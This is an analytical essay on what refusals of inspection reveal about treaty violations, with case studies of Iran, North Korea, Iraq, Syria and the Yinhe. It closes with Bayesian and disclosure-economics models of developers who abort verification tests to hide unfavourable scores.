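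Najafi is right that a lack of knowledge proves nothing by itself. An earthquake could bury a uranium store and leave the Agency unable to verify its contents, and calling that a breach would be absurd. Paragraph 19 would also have little purpose if every failure to verify were automatically non-compliance, because Article XII.C would already cover such failures.

But he takes "breach" to mean "diversion". Article XII.C refers to "any non-compliance", and a safeguards agreement contains many promises besides the one not to make bombs. A state that hides its records has broken one of them even if none of its nuclear material is missing. This reading best fits the 1993 resolution, with the refusal as the non-compliance and the inability to verify as its consequence.

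The important question is therefore why the Agency cannot verify. The answer was clear in North Korea's case because the state had refused access, but it is much harder to establish when another party has bombed the site.

### Leaving the treaty as an answer to inspectors

North Korea's notice of withdrawal in March 1993 showed that a state under pressure can also leave the NPT. Article X lets any member withdraw on three months' notice if it itself decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have jeopardised its supreme interests. The notice must go to the other members and the Security Council and say what the events are. The United States, Britain and Russia, the treaty's official record-keepers, questioned whether North Korea's reasons met the test, but Article X gives nobody the power to reject a notice.

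The safeguards agreement lasts only as long as the state belongs to the NPT. A state that lawfully leaves the treaty therefore ends both the inspectors' rights and its own promise not to build weapons, and it has to give only three months' notice. In North Korea's case, nine months passed between the first inconsistencies in July 1992 and the Board's report. North Korea left in January 2003 with even less notice. It announced that it was ending the suspension of its 1993 notice and that, because only one day of the three months had remained, it would be out of the treaty the next day. Other governments disputed whether it could carry over the old notice, and NPT members have never settled the matter.

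In resolution 1887 of 2009, the Security Council undertook to address any notice of withdrawal without delay. It also affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving, which follows from ordinary treaty law. The Council encouraged countries that export nuclear technology to reserve the right to demand it back if the buyer quits its safeguards agreement or the Board finds the buyer non-compliant.

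Holding a state responsible for past breaches does little good if nobody can establish what they were, and withdrawal removes the inspectors who could. Some proposals made since North Korea's exit try to address this problem. European governments have suggested that nuclear material and equipment acquired while a state was a member should stay under safeguards after it leaves. Pierre Goldschmidt, a former head of the IAEA's safeguards department, went further. He wanted the Security Council to make a binding decision in advance that would apply to any state that leaves while the Board has an unresolved finding of non-compliance against it. The decision would treat the withdrawal as a threat to international peace and require the state to keep admitting inspectors.

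Many non-aligned countries object that Article X gives states a sovereign right to withdraw, and that adding conditions would amend the treaty without the required consent. Another difficulty is that North Korea built its 5-megawatt reactor itself, so no supplier could have asked for it back. Goldschmidt's proposal seems the best of these answers to the speed of withdrawal because it would set the consequence before anyone knew which state would face it, but the five permanent members of the Security Council would each have to give up some freedom to protect a friendly state.

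### Iran before and after the bombing

Iran has not left the NPT. Its dispute with the Agency began when inspectors detected traces of uranium at places Iran had never declared. Western officials suspect that the traces could be evidence of a secret weapons programme that lasted until 2003, according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026). Iran says its programme is entirely peaceful. After six years of inadequate answers from Iran, the Board found on 12 June 2025 that the country's failures to cooperate amounted to non-compliance.

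Israel attacked Iran the next day. Over twelve days, Israel and later the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, destroying or badly damaging the three enrichment plants then known to be working. The IAEA withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and at the end of the month Iran suspended cooperation with the agency under a new law.

Rafael Grossi, the Agency's Director General, at first attributed the break to the attacks rather than to Iran, saying in a speech published by Iran Watch, IAEA (2025), that the attacks had led to an "inevitable suspension" of inspections. He and Iran's foreign minister had just agreed in Cairo on practical steps for resuming inspections. That November the Board demanded full and prompt cooperation, and Iran declared the Cairo agreement terminated. War broke out again in February 2026.

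The Board's resolutions over this period became gradually tougher, and won slightly more votes.

| Date | For–against–abstaining | What the Board decided |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | 19–3–11 | Iran is in non-compliance over undeclared sites; no report to the Security Council yet |
| 20 November 2025 | 19–3–12 | Iran must comply fully and cooperate promptly |
| 10 June 2026 | 21–3–10 | The Agency is not able to verify non-diversion; information and access are essential and urgent |
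| 9 September 2026 | 23–3–8 | The Director General must report Iran to the Security Council |

The Board took almost fifteen months to make a report that the Statute requires. The four Western sponsors, in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), described the delay as patience, meant to give Iran time to choose another course. The delay may have been sensible diplomacy, but it also shows that the Statute's "shall report" sets no deadline.

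The report has had little effect so far. Russia and China voted against it and can veto any new sanctions. The sanctions that the UN Security Council had suspended under the 2015 nuclear deal had already returned in 2025 (Arms Control Association, *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council*, 2026).

### What inspectors lost when they left

The Agency estimated that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent before the strikes. Weapons need about 90 per cent, a short technical step away. Grossi has said the stock could be enough for as many as ten bombs if Iran chose to build them, but that this does not mean Iran has a bomb.

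The Agency does not know where this uranium is. It has lost its *continuity of knowledge*, the unbroken record of where monitored material is, based on seals, cameras and visits. If inspectors returned, they would have to find the material and measure it again. If some were missing, they might struggle to tell whether a bomb had scattered it or somebody had taken it.

Iran also has an enrichment plant that inspectors have never seen. It declared the plant, its fourth, at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, the day before the attack. Diplomats believe the plant is in a tunnel network there that was among the targets. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) describes a confidential report of 13 November 2026 in which the Agency said it was "increasingly concerned" about the plant. As of September, Iran had not given inspectors its exact location.

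When the Board met the following week, Grossi said that the only inspections in the past quarter had been at the Bushehr power station, which the strikes had not damaged. According to The Jerusalem Post's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of a "stonewalling strategy".

### Stonewalling, or the result of an attack?

Western governments argue that whatever caused the break, Iran is now choosing to prolong it. In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran*, a joint statement made that September on behalf of the four governments, Farrey (2026) conceded that safety concerns had affected inspections. But the Agency had repeatedly said that no technical or nuclear safety reason now kept its inspectors out, and they were ready to return at short notice. Iran had also sent no information about its declared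 facilities or material during the three months under review.

Iran argues that its attackers caused the breakdown in verification and now blame Iran for it. Najafi told the Board that safe access to the bombed sites was "materially impossible", and that the Agency had been the first to stop verification, when it pulled out its inspectors. He relied on two rules in the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, one on obligations that have become impossible to perform and the other on a fundamental change of circumstances. He said the loss of continuity of knowledge was a direct consequence of an unlawful war.

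This argument is convincing for the first weeks. Nobody could have inspected a site under bombardment, and Grossi himself called the suspension "inevitable". It becomes less convincing with time, because under the Vienna Convention a temporary impossibility suspends a duty only while it lasts, and the Western powers deny that inspection is still impossible. Reuters reported in November that there had been no major strikes on Iranian nuclear sites since June 2025, although Najafi had told the Board that they were also attacked in 2026. In any case, a government can report how much uranium it has even if a tunnel has collapsed.

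The dates also count against part of Iran's argument. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, said that the alleged non-compliance stemmed from the attacks, according to Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026). But the Board found Iran non-compliant the day before the attacks began, and that finding concerned the old uranium traces. A report carried by Al-Monitor (2026) rightly separates the finding from the newer standoff over the bombed sites. The Board itself blurred the two in June 2026, when it listed the missing access to declared uranium among Iran's failures to remedy its earlier non-compliance.

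Iran's better argument is that inspection results could be used to target further attacks. In November it told IAEA members that it had no guarantee against this, since the United States sits on the Board and would learn of the results. It also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear programme. A government that had moved its uranium would want to keep the new location secret whether it had done so only to save the uranium from bombs or to make weapons, so the refusal is weak evidence of diversion. The fear of attack does not excuse Iran from its duties, but an offer like the one Blix made to North Korea, to protect military secrets during an inspection, would not remove that motive for refusing.

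Iranian officials have not consistently claimed that inspections are impossible, though. In June 2026 the American vice president, JD Vance, announced that Iran would let inspectors return, but Baghaei said the next day that there were no plans for them to visit the damaged sites (Naharnet, *Iran says UN watchdog will not be allowed to inspect*, 2026). In September President Masoud Pezeshkian said that Iran was willing to accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement. On 29 November the head of Iran's nuclear organisation, Mohammad Eslami, set another condition, that the IAEA first condemn the strikes (Benari, *Iran demands IAEA condemn US and Israeli strikes before inspections*, 2026). Condemnation would not clear rubble or make tunnels safer, so if Iran would open the sites in exchange for it, Iran is able to open them now.

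## How often did a refusal turn out to hide a violation?

In three of the six well-known cases below, the state was hiding the kind of violation that others suspected, and in the other three it was not. Outsiders usually found out because a war, a change of government or a bargain let them see what the state had kept from them. Other disputes remain unresolved. Nobody yet knows whether Iran's refusal hides missing uranium, and North Korea never opened the two sites it closed to inspectors in 1993.

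| Who refused what | Reason given | What outsiders found | How certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq, 1991: entry to a military base, then nuclear documents | The papers were personnel files and the team's leader was a spy | Equipment for enriching uranium; work on a bomb design | Certain; Iraq soon admitted the enrichment |
| Syria, 2008–24: return visits to a bombed building, and visits to related sites | The sites were military, not nuclear | An almost finished reactor and its fuel | Very high for the reactor; its purpose is unproven |
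| Syria, 2014–24: a full account of its chemical weapons, and a visa for the lead expert | The account was complete; a state may reject an expert | Undeclared munitions, chemicals and sites | Certain that the account was false; the full extent is unknown |
| China, 1993: an American search of the ship *Yinhe* | The ship had no such cargo and the United States had no right to search it | Neither of the suspected chemicals | High |
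| North Korea, 1998–99: tunnels at Kumchang-ri | The site was not nuclear; a visit would cost $300 million | Empty tunnels | High that there was no reactor; the tunnels' purpose is unknown |
| Iraq, 1998–2003: all inspectors until 2002, then full cooperation | Inspectors were spies; sanctions should end first | No weapons stockpiles or active nuclear programme | High, after a long search of an occupied country |

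### Iraq in 1991

After Iraq lost the Gulf War, Security Council resolution 687 of April 1991 made disarmament a condition of the ceasefire. Iraq had to declare its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors oversee their destruction. The IAEA handled the nuclear work, and a new UN commission, UNSCOM, handled the rest.

That June, inspectors asked to enter a military base at Abu Ghraib, where satellite pictures had shown Iraqis moving large disc-shaped objects. Guards kept the team out for several days, and by the time they let it in, the objects were gone. On 28 June the inspectors found them at another base, on a convoy of lorries that was leaving. Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots, but the team photographed the convoy, which was carrying parts of calutrons, machines that use magnets to separate uranium isotopes. Within about ten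 days Iraq admitted that it had been enriching uranium.

In September another team found papers in Baghdad about the design of a nuclear weapon. Iraqi officials took some of them away. When the team refused to give up the rest, the officials held 44 inspectors in a car park for four days. Iraq said the papers included personnel files and accused the team's leader, David Kay, of working for American intelligence. The inspectors eventually left with the documents.

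Iraq also secretly destroyed most of its undeclared chemical weapons, biological weapons and missiles that summer, which mattered more in the long run. It kept poor records of the destruction, so it could no longer prove that those weapons were gone.

### Syria's reactor

In September 2007 Israeli aircraft destroyed a building at Dair Alzour in eastern Syria. Syria cleared the ruins and built over them. It let IAEA inspectors visit once, in June 2008, but would not let them return or see three other sites that they thought were connected. It said all the sites were military and had nothing to do with nuclear work. Samples from the one visit contained particles of processed uranium. Syria said these came from Israeli missiles, which the IAEA thought unlikely.

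In May 2011 the Agency assessed that the building had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared, and the IAEA (2025) has since restated this. The Board found Syria in non-compliance the following month, by 17 votes to 6 with 11 abstentions. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026), this finding covered both the undeclared construction and the failure to provide information. The Board went further than it had with North Korea in 1993, when it found only that the state had denied access and information. It reported Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

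The evidence improved slowly. In 2024 inspectors took samples at the three related sites. Arms Control Today (2025) reports that samples from one site contained many particles of processed natural uranium, some of them consistent with turning ore concentrate into uranium oxide. President Bashar al-Assad fell from power in December 2024, and in June 2025 his successor, Ahmad al-Sharaa, gave the Agency unrestricted access.

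In July 2026 the new government told the Agency about another site. *Assad-era Syrian reactor was configured for nuclear weapons, IAEA chief says* (Liechtenstein, 2026) reports that inspectors tore down walls and went through narrow passages to reach about 73 tonnes of hidden uranium metal. Of this, 55 tonnes were fuel rods and the rest was scrap and waste (Al-Monitor, 2026). Excavation at Dair Alzour had uncovered a cooling system consistent with a reactor. Inspectors found no nuclear material at two other places they visited that August, though they were still waiting for sample results.

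This confirms that Syria broke its duty to declare the reactor and the fuel, but it does not establish whether Syria meant to build a bomb. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) quotes Rafael Grossi as saying that the reactor was "almost completed" and very efficient at producing material for weapons, but that the old government's intentions "cannot be judged". Britain said in a statement, *Syria* (Farrey, 2026), that it still wanted to know where the material had come from.

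On 9 September 2026, the Board resolved that Syria was no longer in non-compliance and voted to report Iran to the Security Council, according to Al-Monitor's *IAEA board draws line under past Syrian nuclear activities* (2026). The Syria resolution came nineteen years after the bombing, and Assad's government had kept the fuel hidden for seventeen of those years.

### Syria's chemical weapons

Assad's government never shut chemical weapons inspectors out completely. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, a suburb of Damascus. It gave up the chemicals it had declared, and other countries destroyed them. From 2014 a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) tried to resolve the gaps and contradictions in the declaration, and Syria gave the team some access and answered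 some of its questions.

In July 2022, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, told the Security Council that Syria had repeatedly refused a visa to the team's lead technical expert, which prevented the next round of talks in Damascus (*The situation in the Middle East*, 2022). Syria had declared that it never used a certain plant to make nerve agents, and still had not answered the OPCW's request to declare the agents it had made there. It also had not explained why two gas cylinders from the scene of a 2018 chemical attack had been moved, without authorisation, to a site where an air raid reportedly destroyed them.

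At the same meeting, Russia's representative, Dmitry Polyanskiy, defended the visa refusal by saying that any sovereign state may reject an expert, that Syria had been willing to meet in The Hague and to continue by letter, and that the OPCW was presuming Syria guilty. However, the Security Council had required Syria in 2013 to admit anyone the OPCW designated. Rejecting the expert would have been reasonable under many treaties, which let a host strike individual inspectors off a list. Syria had also agreed to send the missing information in writing, and could have done so if the expert was the only problem.

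After Assad's fall, the OPCW could investigate for itself. By July 2025 its Director-General had "no doubt" that the former authorities had continuously tried to mislead it, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the 109th Session* (2025). The OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that Syria had declared 26 locations, while the OPCW had information on more than 100 others that might have been involved in the programme. Its staff had visited more than 20 places and taken 19 samples, some from decaying buried barrels that contained chemical warfare agents. In May 2026 a team found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets.

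UN News' *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reports that the rockets included the type used at Ghouta. In June the new government amended Syria's declaration to add a production facility, two storage sites, empty munitions and a chemical used to make nerve agents, according to Nakamitsu's remarks in the UN Security Council's *The situation in the Middle East* (2026). Asharq Al-Awsat's *OPCW Praises Damascus Authorities for Addressing Legacy of Assad-Era Chemical Weapons* (2026) reports that the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 of the bombs in August.

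The bombs were empty, but the Convention counts a munition designed to spread poison as a chemical weapon even if it has never been filled. It is less clear how much Assad's government was still hiding when it fell. The figure of 100 is a count of suspected sites, and in May the OPCW said only that at least four of those it had visited might need to be declared. It had settled 7 of its 26 outstanding questions. Nobody has shown that the visa refusal itself kept inspectors from finding any of the bombs.

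Some questions about Syria's chemical weapons may never be answered. Israel bombed chemical weapons sites after Assad's fall, and Flatoff (2026), in *New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, reports that Syria's own ambassador to the OPCW does not expect a completely accurate declaration. Evidence has also disappeared under the new, cooperative government. According to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), inspectors went to a base near Aleppo in January 2026 to examine 75 undeclared cylinders and found them gone. Syrian officials first said they did not know where the cylinders were, then said the next day that somebody had taken them to a scrapyard a month earlier, an explanation hardly anyone would have believed from Assad's officials. The inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that might have come from the cylinders.

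### The ship and the tunnels

In the summer of 1993 the United States told China that a Chinese container ship, the *Yinhe*, was carrying two chemicals to Iran. They were thiodiglycol, an ingredient of mustard gas, and thionyl chloride, which can be used to make both mustard gas and nerve agents. China denied it, with President Jiang Zemin giving his personal assurance, and refused to let Americans search the ship. China had no duty to allow a search, because the Chemical Weapons Convention was not yet in force and normally only the country whose flag a ship flies has authority over it on the high seas.

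The *Yinhe* waited off the Gulf for about three weeks while American forces watched it and ports turned it away. The two governments then agreed that Saudi officials would search it at Dammam with American experts advising. The searchers found neither chemical in the containers. No evidence has emerged that anyone threw the chemicals overboard before the search, though this is possible in theory. The United States said it had acted in good faith on its intelligence and refused to apologise.

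In August 1998, the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence agencies had spotted a vast underground construction site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea, about 40 kilometres from Yongbyon. The agencies suspected that it was for a secret reactor or a plant for separating plutonium, either of which would have wrecked the 1994 deal to freeze the country's nuclear plants. North Korea denied that the site was nuclear and demanded $300 million for a visit.

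The United States refused to pay cash for access. But in March 1999 it and North Korea agreed on a visit, and the United States promised to help North Korea grow potatoes. It also sent a great deal of food through the UN, but denied that this was connected to the inspection. In May an American team spent several days in the tunnels, which were unfinished and almost empty. The State Department concluded that the tunnels held no reactor or plutonium plant, finished or under construction, and that their layout was not suited to either. A second visit a year later found nothing new.

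North Korea had nine months' warning, long enough to remove equipment. Changing the shape of the tunnels would have been much harder, so their layout is better evidence than the fact that they were empty. But nobody outside North Korea has established what the tunnels were for.

### Resolution 1441 and the weapons Iraq no longer had

In 1997 and 1998, Iraq barred inspectors from Saddam Hussein's palaces, citing its sovereignty. After the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, negotiated access, inspectors and diplomats visited eight presidential sites and found no banned weapons. The inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, just before the United States and Britain bombed it, and Iraq refused to readmit them for almost four years.

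The Security Council gave Iraq a "final opportunity" to disarm in resolution 1441, adopted unanimously on 8 November 2002. It decided that Iraq was already in "material breach" of its obligations, partly because Iraq had failed to cooperate with inspectors. In treaty law, a material breach is serious enough to let the other parties suspend or end the agreement, so applying the phrase to a ceasefire suggested that the war might resume.

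Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in a new declaration, and failure at any time to comply and "cooperate fully", would be a further material breach. The Council did not require proof that Iraq had any weapons, so an Iraq that had disarmed but told inspectors less than it knew would still be in breach. Of the rules discussed so far, this comes closest to a deemed violation, but the resolution did not say who would decide on the punishment, which is an important gap.

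UN Security Council Resolution 1441 said that inspectors would report any failure by Iraq to comply and the Council would meet to consider it. France, Russia and China took this to mean that only the Council could authorise force. The United States and Britain argued that a further breach would revive the authority to use force that the Council had given in 1990, before the Gulf War. Britain's attorney general, Peter Goldsmith, advised on 7 March 2003 that there was a reasonable case for this view but that a further resolution would be the safest legal course. No further resolution passed, and the invasion began two weeks after his advice.

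Between November 2002 and March 2003, Iraq was no longer refusing entry. UN chemical, biological and missile inspectors carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, usually with prompt access. Iraq resisted in other ways. It delayed surveillance flights, and its scientists were reluctant to talk without a government official present. Its declaration of about 12,000 pages left most of the old questions unanswered. Hans Blix, who had moved from the IAEA to lead these inspections, told the Council in February that it must not assume weapons existed merely because Iraq had not accounted for them, but that it could not exclude the possibility either.

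The Iraq Survey Group, a large American-led team, searched the country after the invasion. In its main report, published in October 2004, it concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile and ended its nuclear weapons programme in 1991. It found no sign that Iraq had resumed making chemical weapons. Iraq had still broken some rules. Its Al Samoud 2 missiles, which UN inspectors had been destroying, flew farther than the permitted 150 kilometres, and soldiers later found thousands of chemical shells and bombs. But these munitions dated from before 1991 and did not amount to the active programmes that the American and British governments had described.

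### Why Saddam kept others guessing

According to the Survey Group, Saddam had to convince the UN that he had disarmed to get sanctions lifted. But he also wanted Iran, which had fought Iraq for eight years in the 1980s, to suspect that he had not disarmed, so that it would be deterred from attacking. He hoped to rebuild his weapons programmes once sanctions ended, though the Group found no written plan to do so.

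Saddam confirmed part of this after his capture. In 2004 he told his FBI interrogator, George Piro, that he had worried more about Iran discovering Iraq's weaknesses than about what the United States would do if he kept inspectors out. He may have wanted to make a disastrous policy sound clever, but the motive is plausible, and economists have since modelled this kind of deliberate ambiguity.

The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer gave a different explanation in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020), based partly on captured Iraqi records. She argued that much of the confusion came from fear and poor control within the government. Iraq's leaders were unsure whether admitting past deceptions would bring relief or more punishment, and lower-level officials did not always carry out orders to cooperate.

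The Survey Group found that Iraqi scientists had dumped anthrax near one of Saddam's palaces in 1991 and were still too afraid of his reaction to tell inspectors in 2003. This left a gap in the anthrax figures that inspectors could not explain, and the theory that Saddam was bluffing to deter Iran would not have helped them. That theory better explains the years when Iraq kept everyone out, while Braut-Hegghammer's account better explains the last months, when Saddam badly needed people to believe him and they did not.

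### The innocent motives, and what might overcome them

A state may refuse inspection to protect a secret unrelated to any violation. Iraq's complaint that inspectors were spying was self-serving but had some basis. American newspapers reported in 1999 that the United States had used UNSCOM's work to eavesdrop on the communications of Saddam's security services. A ruler who feared assassination had good reason to keep inspectors out of his palaces, whether or not he was hiding banned weapons there.

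China's motive seems to have been mainly pride. It knew, or could quickly find out, what was on its ship, so an early search would have revealed few secrets. But it would have meant submitting to the American navy without any legal duty to. The solution was to have someone else search the ship. North Korea wanted to be paid, and it could get money for an innocent site only while the Americans were worried about it.

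Managed access can protect a secret, a neutral inspector can spare a government's pride, and those seeking access can sometimes agree to pay for it. A refusal meant to preserve deterrence is harder to accommodate. If Saddam wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had banned weapons, any inspection thorough enough to convince the Security Council would also have removed Iran's doubt. Keeping the findings confidential would not have helped much, because the Council would have revealed them by lifting sanctions.

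A state can have these motives whether or not it is hiding a violation. Assad's government presumably had ordinary military secrets too, and a state hiding a reactor can demand payment for a visit as easily as one hiding an empty tunnel.

### Why three out of six is not a rate

The cases in the table are not a random sample, so they don't show that half of all refusals hide a violation. Each case became famous because a powerful government already suspected something and had some intelligence to support its suspicion. Under the conventional forces treaty, European states could lawfully turn inspectors away from an area, and nobody went back years later to find out what had been there. If those refusals were mostly innocent, the share of all refusals that hide a violation is much lower than the table suggests.

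The way the truth emerges distorts the count in the opposite direction. An innocent state can clear itself by allowing inspection, as China did after a few weeks and North Korea after nine months. A guilty state has a strong reason to keep refusing, and outsiders may learn the truth only if it loses a war or its government falls. Suppose that twenty suspected states refuse inspection and ten of them are hiding a violation. If eight of the innocent states later allow inspection but only two of the guilty governments fall, two of the ten settled cases will be violations, and a historian would put the rate at 20 per cent when it was really 50.

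Nobody knows which distortion is larger. The unsettled cases could also change the answer. North Korea's two closed sites are probably the most important of these, because the chemical evidence of undeclared plutonium was strong.

Even the counting is arbitrary. The table counts Iraq's many obstructions of inspectors in 1991 as one case, but counts two for Assad's government. Adding Saddam's palaces as a separate case would put more cases on the innocent side than on the guilty side. Iraq in 2003 is on the innocent side only because the question was about stockpiles and nuclear weapons. If the question had been whether Iraq was breaking any disarmament rule, its missiles would have counted as a violation. The table also includes no states that simply let inspectors in, so it cannot show whether violators refuse more often than other states.

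The cases are also not independent of one another. In 1991 inspectors learned that Iraq would lie, move equipment and obstruct them to protect a real weapons programme. Eleven years later, many analysts took its incomplete answers as the same kind of concealment. A commission appointed by President George W. Bush reported in 2005 that American intelligence agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgements about Iraq's weapons. It criticised analysts for, among other things, starting out by assuming that Iraq was still hiding weapons and treating the lack of evidence as a sign of how well it was hiding them.

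## How much does a missing result reveal?

The historical cases don't supply reliable refusal rates for violators and compliant parties, but an observer can still estimate these rates roughly. The observer can then work out what follows from them using Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability given new evidence.

### An abort in a pass/fail test

Suppose that 1,000 developers take a test that shows whether they have broken an agreement, and that 100 of them have. Half of the violators, or 50 developers, abort the test. Of the 900 compliant developers, 2 per cent, or 18, also abort, mostly because of crashes. That leaves 68 developers without a result, of whom 50 are violators. An abort should therefore raise an observer's estimate of the chance that a developer is a violator from 10 per cent to about 74 per cent.

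If 10 per cent of compliant developers also abort to protect their secrets, they account for 90 aborts. The violators still account for 50, so the probability of a violation after an abort is 50 in 140, or about 36 per cent. This is more than triple the probability before the abort, but the developer is still more likely to be compliant than not.

The strength of the evidence depends on how many times more often violators abort than compliant parties do. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of a violation before the abort by this ratio. Those odds were 1 to 9. If violators abort 50 per cent of the time and compliant parties 2 per cent, the ratio is 25 and the odds become 25 to 9. With a ratio of 5, they become 5 to 9. The table shows the probability of a violation after an abort for three starting points, assuming throughout that violators abort half the time.

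| Compliant parties abort | Starting from 1% | Starting from 10% | Starting from 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of the time | 20% | 74% | 91% |
| 10% of the time | 5% | 36% | 68% |
| 50% of the time | 1% | 10% | 30% |

Two observers can agree on everything about an abort and still reach different conclusions because they had different estimates of the developer's guilt beforehand. An ally who had put the probability of guilt at 1 per cent would think the developer probably innocent, while a rival who had put it at 30 per cent would be almost certain of its guilt.

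The bottom row describes a party with a strong innocent reason to refuse, as Russia probably had in 2022. If Russia would have refused inspections 80 per cent of the time when within its warhead limit and 95 per cent of the time when over it, the refusal would raise a 10 per cent suspicion that Russia was over the limit only to about 12 per cent. Those rates are guesses, but they support the State Department's caution.

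These calculations are weak because they treat abort rates as fixed, when a violator's decision to abort depends on what it expects others to conclude. Economists have studied this kind of decision since the early 1980s, mostly in markets where sellers know more about their goods than buyers do.

### Why observers might read silence as the worst result

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) argue that a seller who can prove a product's quality will end up revealing it, however poor it is. The argument also works for test scores. Suppose every developer has a safety score between 0 and 1, all scores are equally likely, and everyone knows the scores exist. A developer can publish its score or withhold it, but can't fake one, and it wants others to think its score is as high as possible.

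Observers might begin by expecting every developer below 0.5 to keep quiet. They would then treat silence as a score of 0.25, the average among the silent developers. But any developer above 0.25, such as one with 0.4, would do better to publish. Once those developers have published, the average among the silent ones is 0.125, and those above 0.125 have a reason to publish too. The average keeps halving until only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing, and observers then treat silence as a zero. Economists call this process unravelling.

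Milgrom's proof replaces the rounds with a single argument about a salesman who has several pieces of data about a product and may hide any of them but not misreport them. Because he can always disclose everything, he will hide something only if that leaves the buyer with at least as high an opinion of the product as full disclosure would. The buyer's opinion is therefore never too low. It is also right on average, because the buyer understands the salesman's strategy, so it must be right every time.

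Milgrom called the buyer's attitude "extreme skepticism", and it applies to vague statements as well as to silence. If the salesman says only that a product "meets or exceeds" a standard, the buyer infers that it does not exceed the standard by much. Milgrom also considered a buyer who has time for only a few pieces of data. The salesman reports the most favourable ones, and the buyer assumes that the rest are no better than the worst one reported. Someone reading five evaluation results from a developer that had run twenty would have reason to be equally cautious about the other fifteen.

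If unravelling worked perfectly, treaties would not need to deem refusal a violation, because observers would already treat every refusal as a failed test. But unravelling depends on several assumptions that often do not hold in verification.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Everyone knows that the party has a result | A crash may have destroyed the result |
| Proving the result costs the party nothing | An inspection would expose military secrets |
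| The party cannot falsify the result | A state removes equipment before inspectors arrive |
| The party wants others to believe the favourable result | A state wants an enemy to suspect that it has weapons |
| Observers draw the full conclusion from silence | They give the party the benefit of the doubt |

An enclave helps with the third assumption but not the first, because the chip's signature only shows which program produced the score. Milgrom recognised that the first assumption is strong, since it lets the buyer verify even the statement "I have reported everything I know".

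### How one crash gives cover to nine strategic aborts

*Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) examines why company managers withhold forecasts and similar information when releasing it would do no commercial harm. One explanation it offers is that investors do not know whether a manager has any information to release. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (Jung and Kwon, 1988) develops this explanation mathematically. Managers with good news disclose it, while those with bad news stay silent because investors cannot tell them apart from managers with no news.

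Because test runs sometimes crash, a developer can also hide an unfavorable score by aborting the run. Suppose again that all scores between 0 and 1 are equally likely. The run crashes with probability c, whatever the score would have been. If it doesn't crash, the developer sees the score first and can abort before anyone else sees it. Outsiders know c but can't tell a crash from a strategic abort.

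Observers should treat a missing result as equal to the average score of all the runs that produce no result. Call that average t. A developer with a score above t does better to release it, and one with a score below t does better to abort, so t is also the cutoff for aborting. The missing results then come from two sources:

- Crashes make up a share c of all runs, and their average score would have been 1/2.
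- Strategic aborts make up a share (1 − c)t, because the run must not crash and the score must be below t. Their average score is t/2.

The average over both groups has to equal t:

t = [c × 1/2 + (1 − c)t × t/2] ÷ [c + (1 − c)t]

Multiplying out and collecting terms gives t² = c(1 − t)². Taking the square root of both sides gives t = √c(1 − t), and therefore

t = √c/(1 + √c).

The total share of missing results is c + (1 − c)t. Since 1 − c = (1 − √c)(1 + √c), the second term equals √c − c, so the total is √c.

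| Crash rate (c) | Cutoff (t) | Runs with no result (√c) | Strategic aborts per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.01 | 1% | 99 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 10% | 9 |
| 4% | 0.17 | 20% | 4 |
| 25% | 0.33 | 50% | 1 |

With a crash rate of 1 per cent, 1,000 runs produce 10 crashes and 90 strategic aborts, so nine in ten missing results are deliberate. If runs never crashed, observers would treat a missing result as a zero and hardly anyone would abort. But crashes hit ordinary developers, whose scores average 0.5, so a developer with a very low score gains by aborting and being grouped with them. Each abort lowers the group's average score, which makes aborting less attractive to the next developer. After 90 aborts, a developer with a score of 0.09 no longer gains by aborting.

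Better engineering can't easily fix this, because the share of missing results is proportional to the square root of the crash rate. Halving that share requires a machine that crashes a quarter as often. Other developers' aborts also harm those whose machines really crash, because observers treat each missing result as 0.09, while the results lost to real crashes would have averaged 0.5.

How far does this depend on all scores being equally likely? Gietzmann and Ostaszewski (2012), in *Why managers with low forecast precision select high disclosure intensity*, give Jung and Kwon's equation for any distribution. In the notation used here it is

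c/(1 − c) × (m − t) = H(t),

where m is the average score and H(t) is the average amount by which a score falls short of t, counting scores above t as zero. With equally likely scores, m is 1/2 and H(t) is t²/2, which leads back to the same cutoff. If high scores are more common, with their frequency rising in a straight line from zero at the bottom of the scale, a 1 per cent crash rate leaves about 6 per cent of runs without a result. If low scores are more common in the same way, the figure is about 11 per cent. The exact number changes, but strategic aborts still outnumber crashes by more than five to one.

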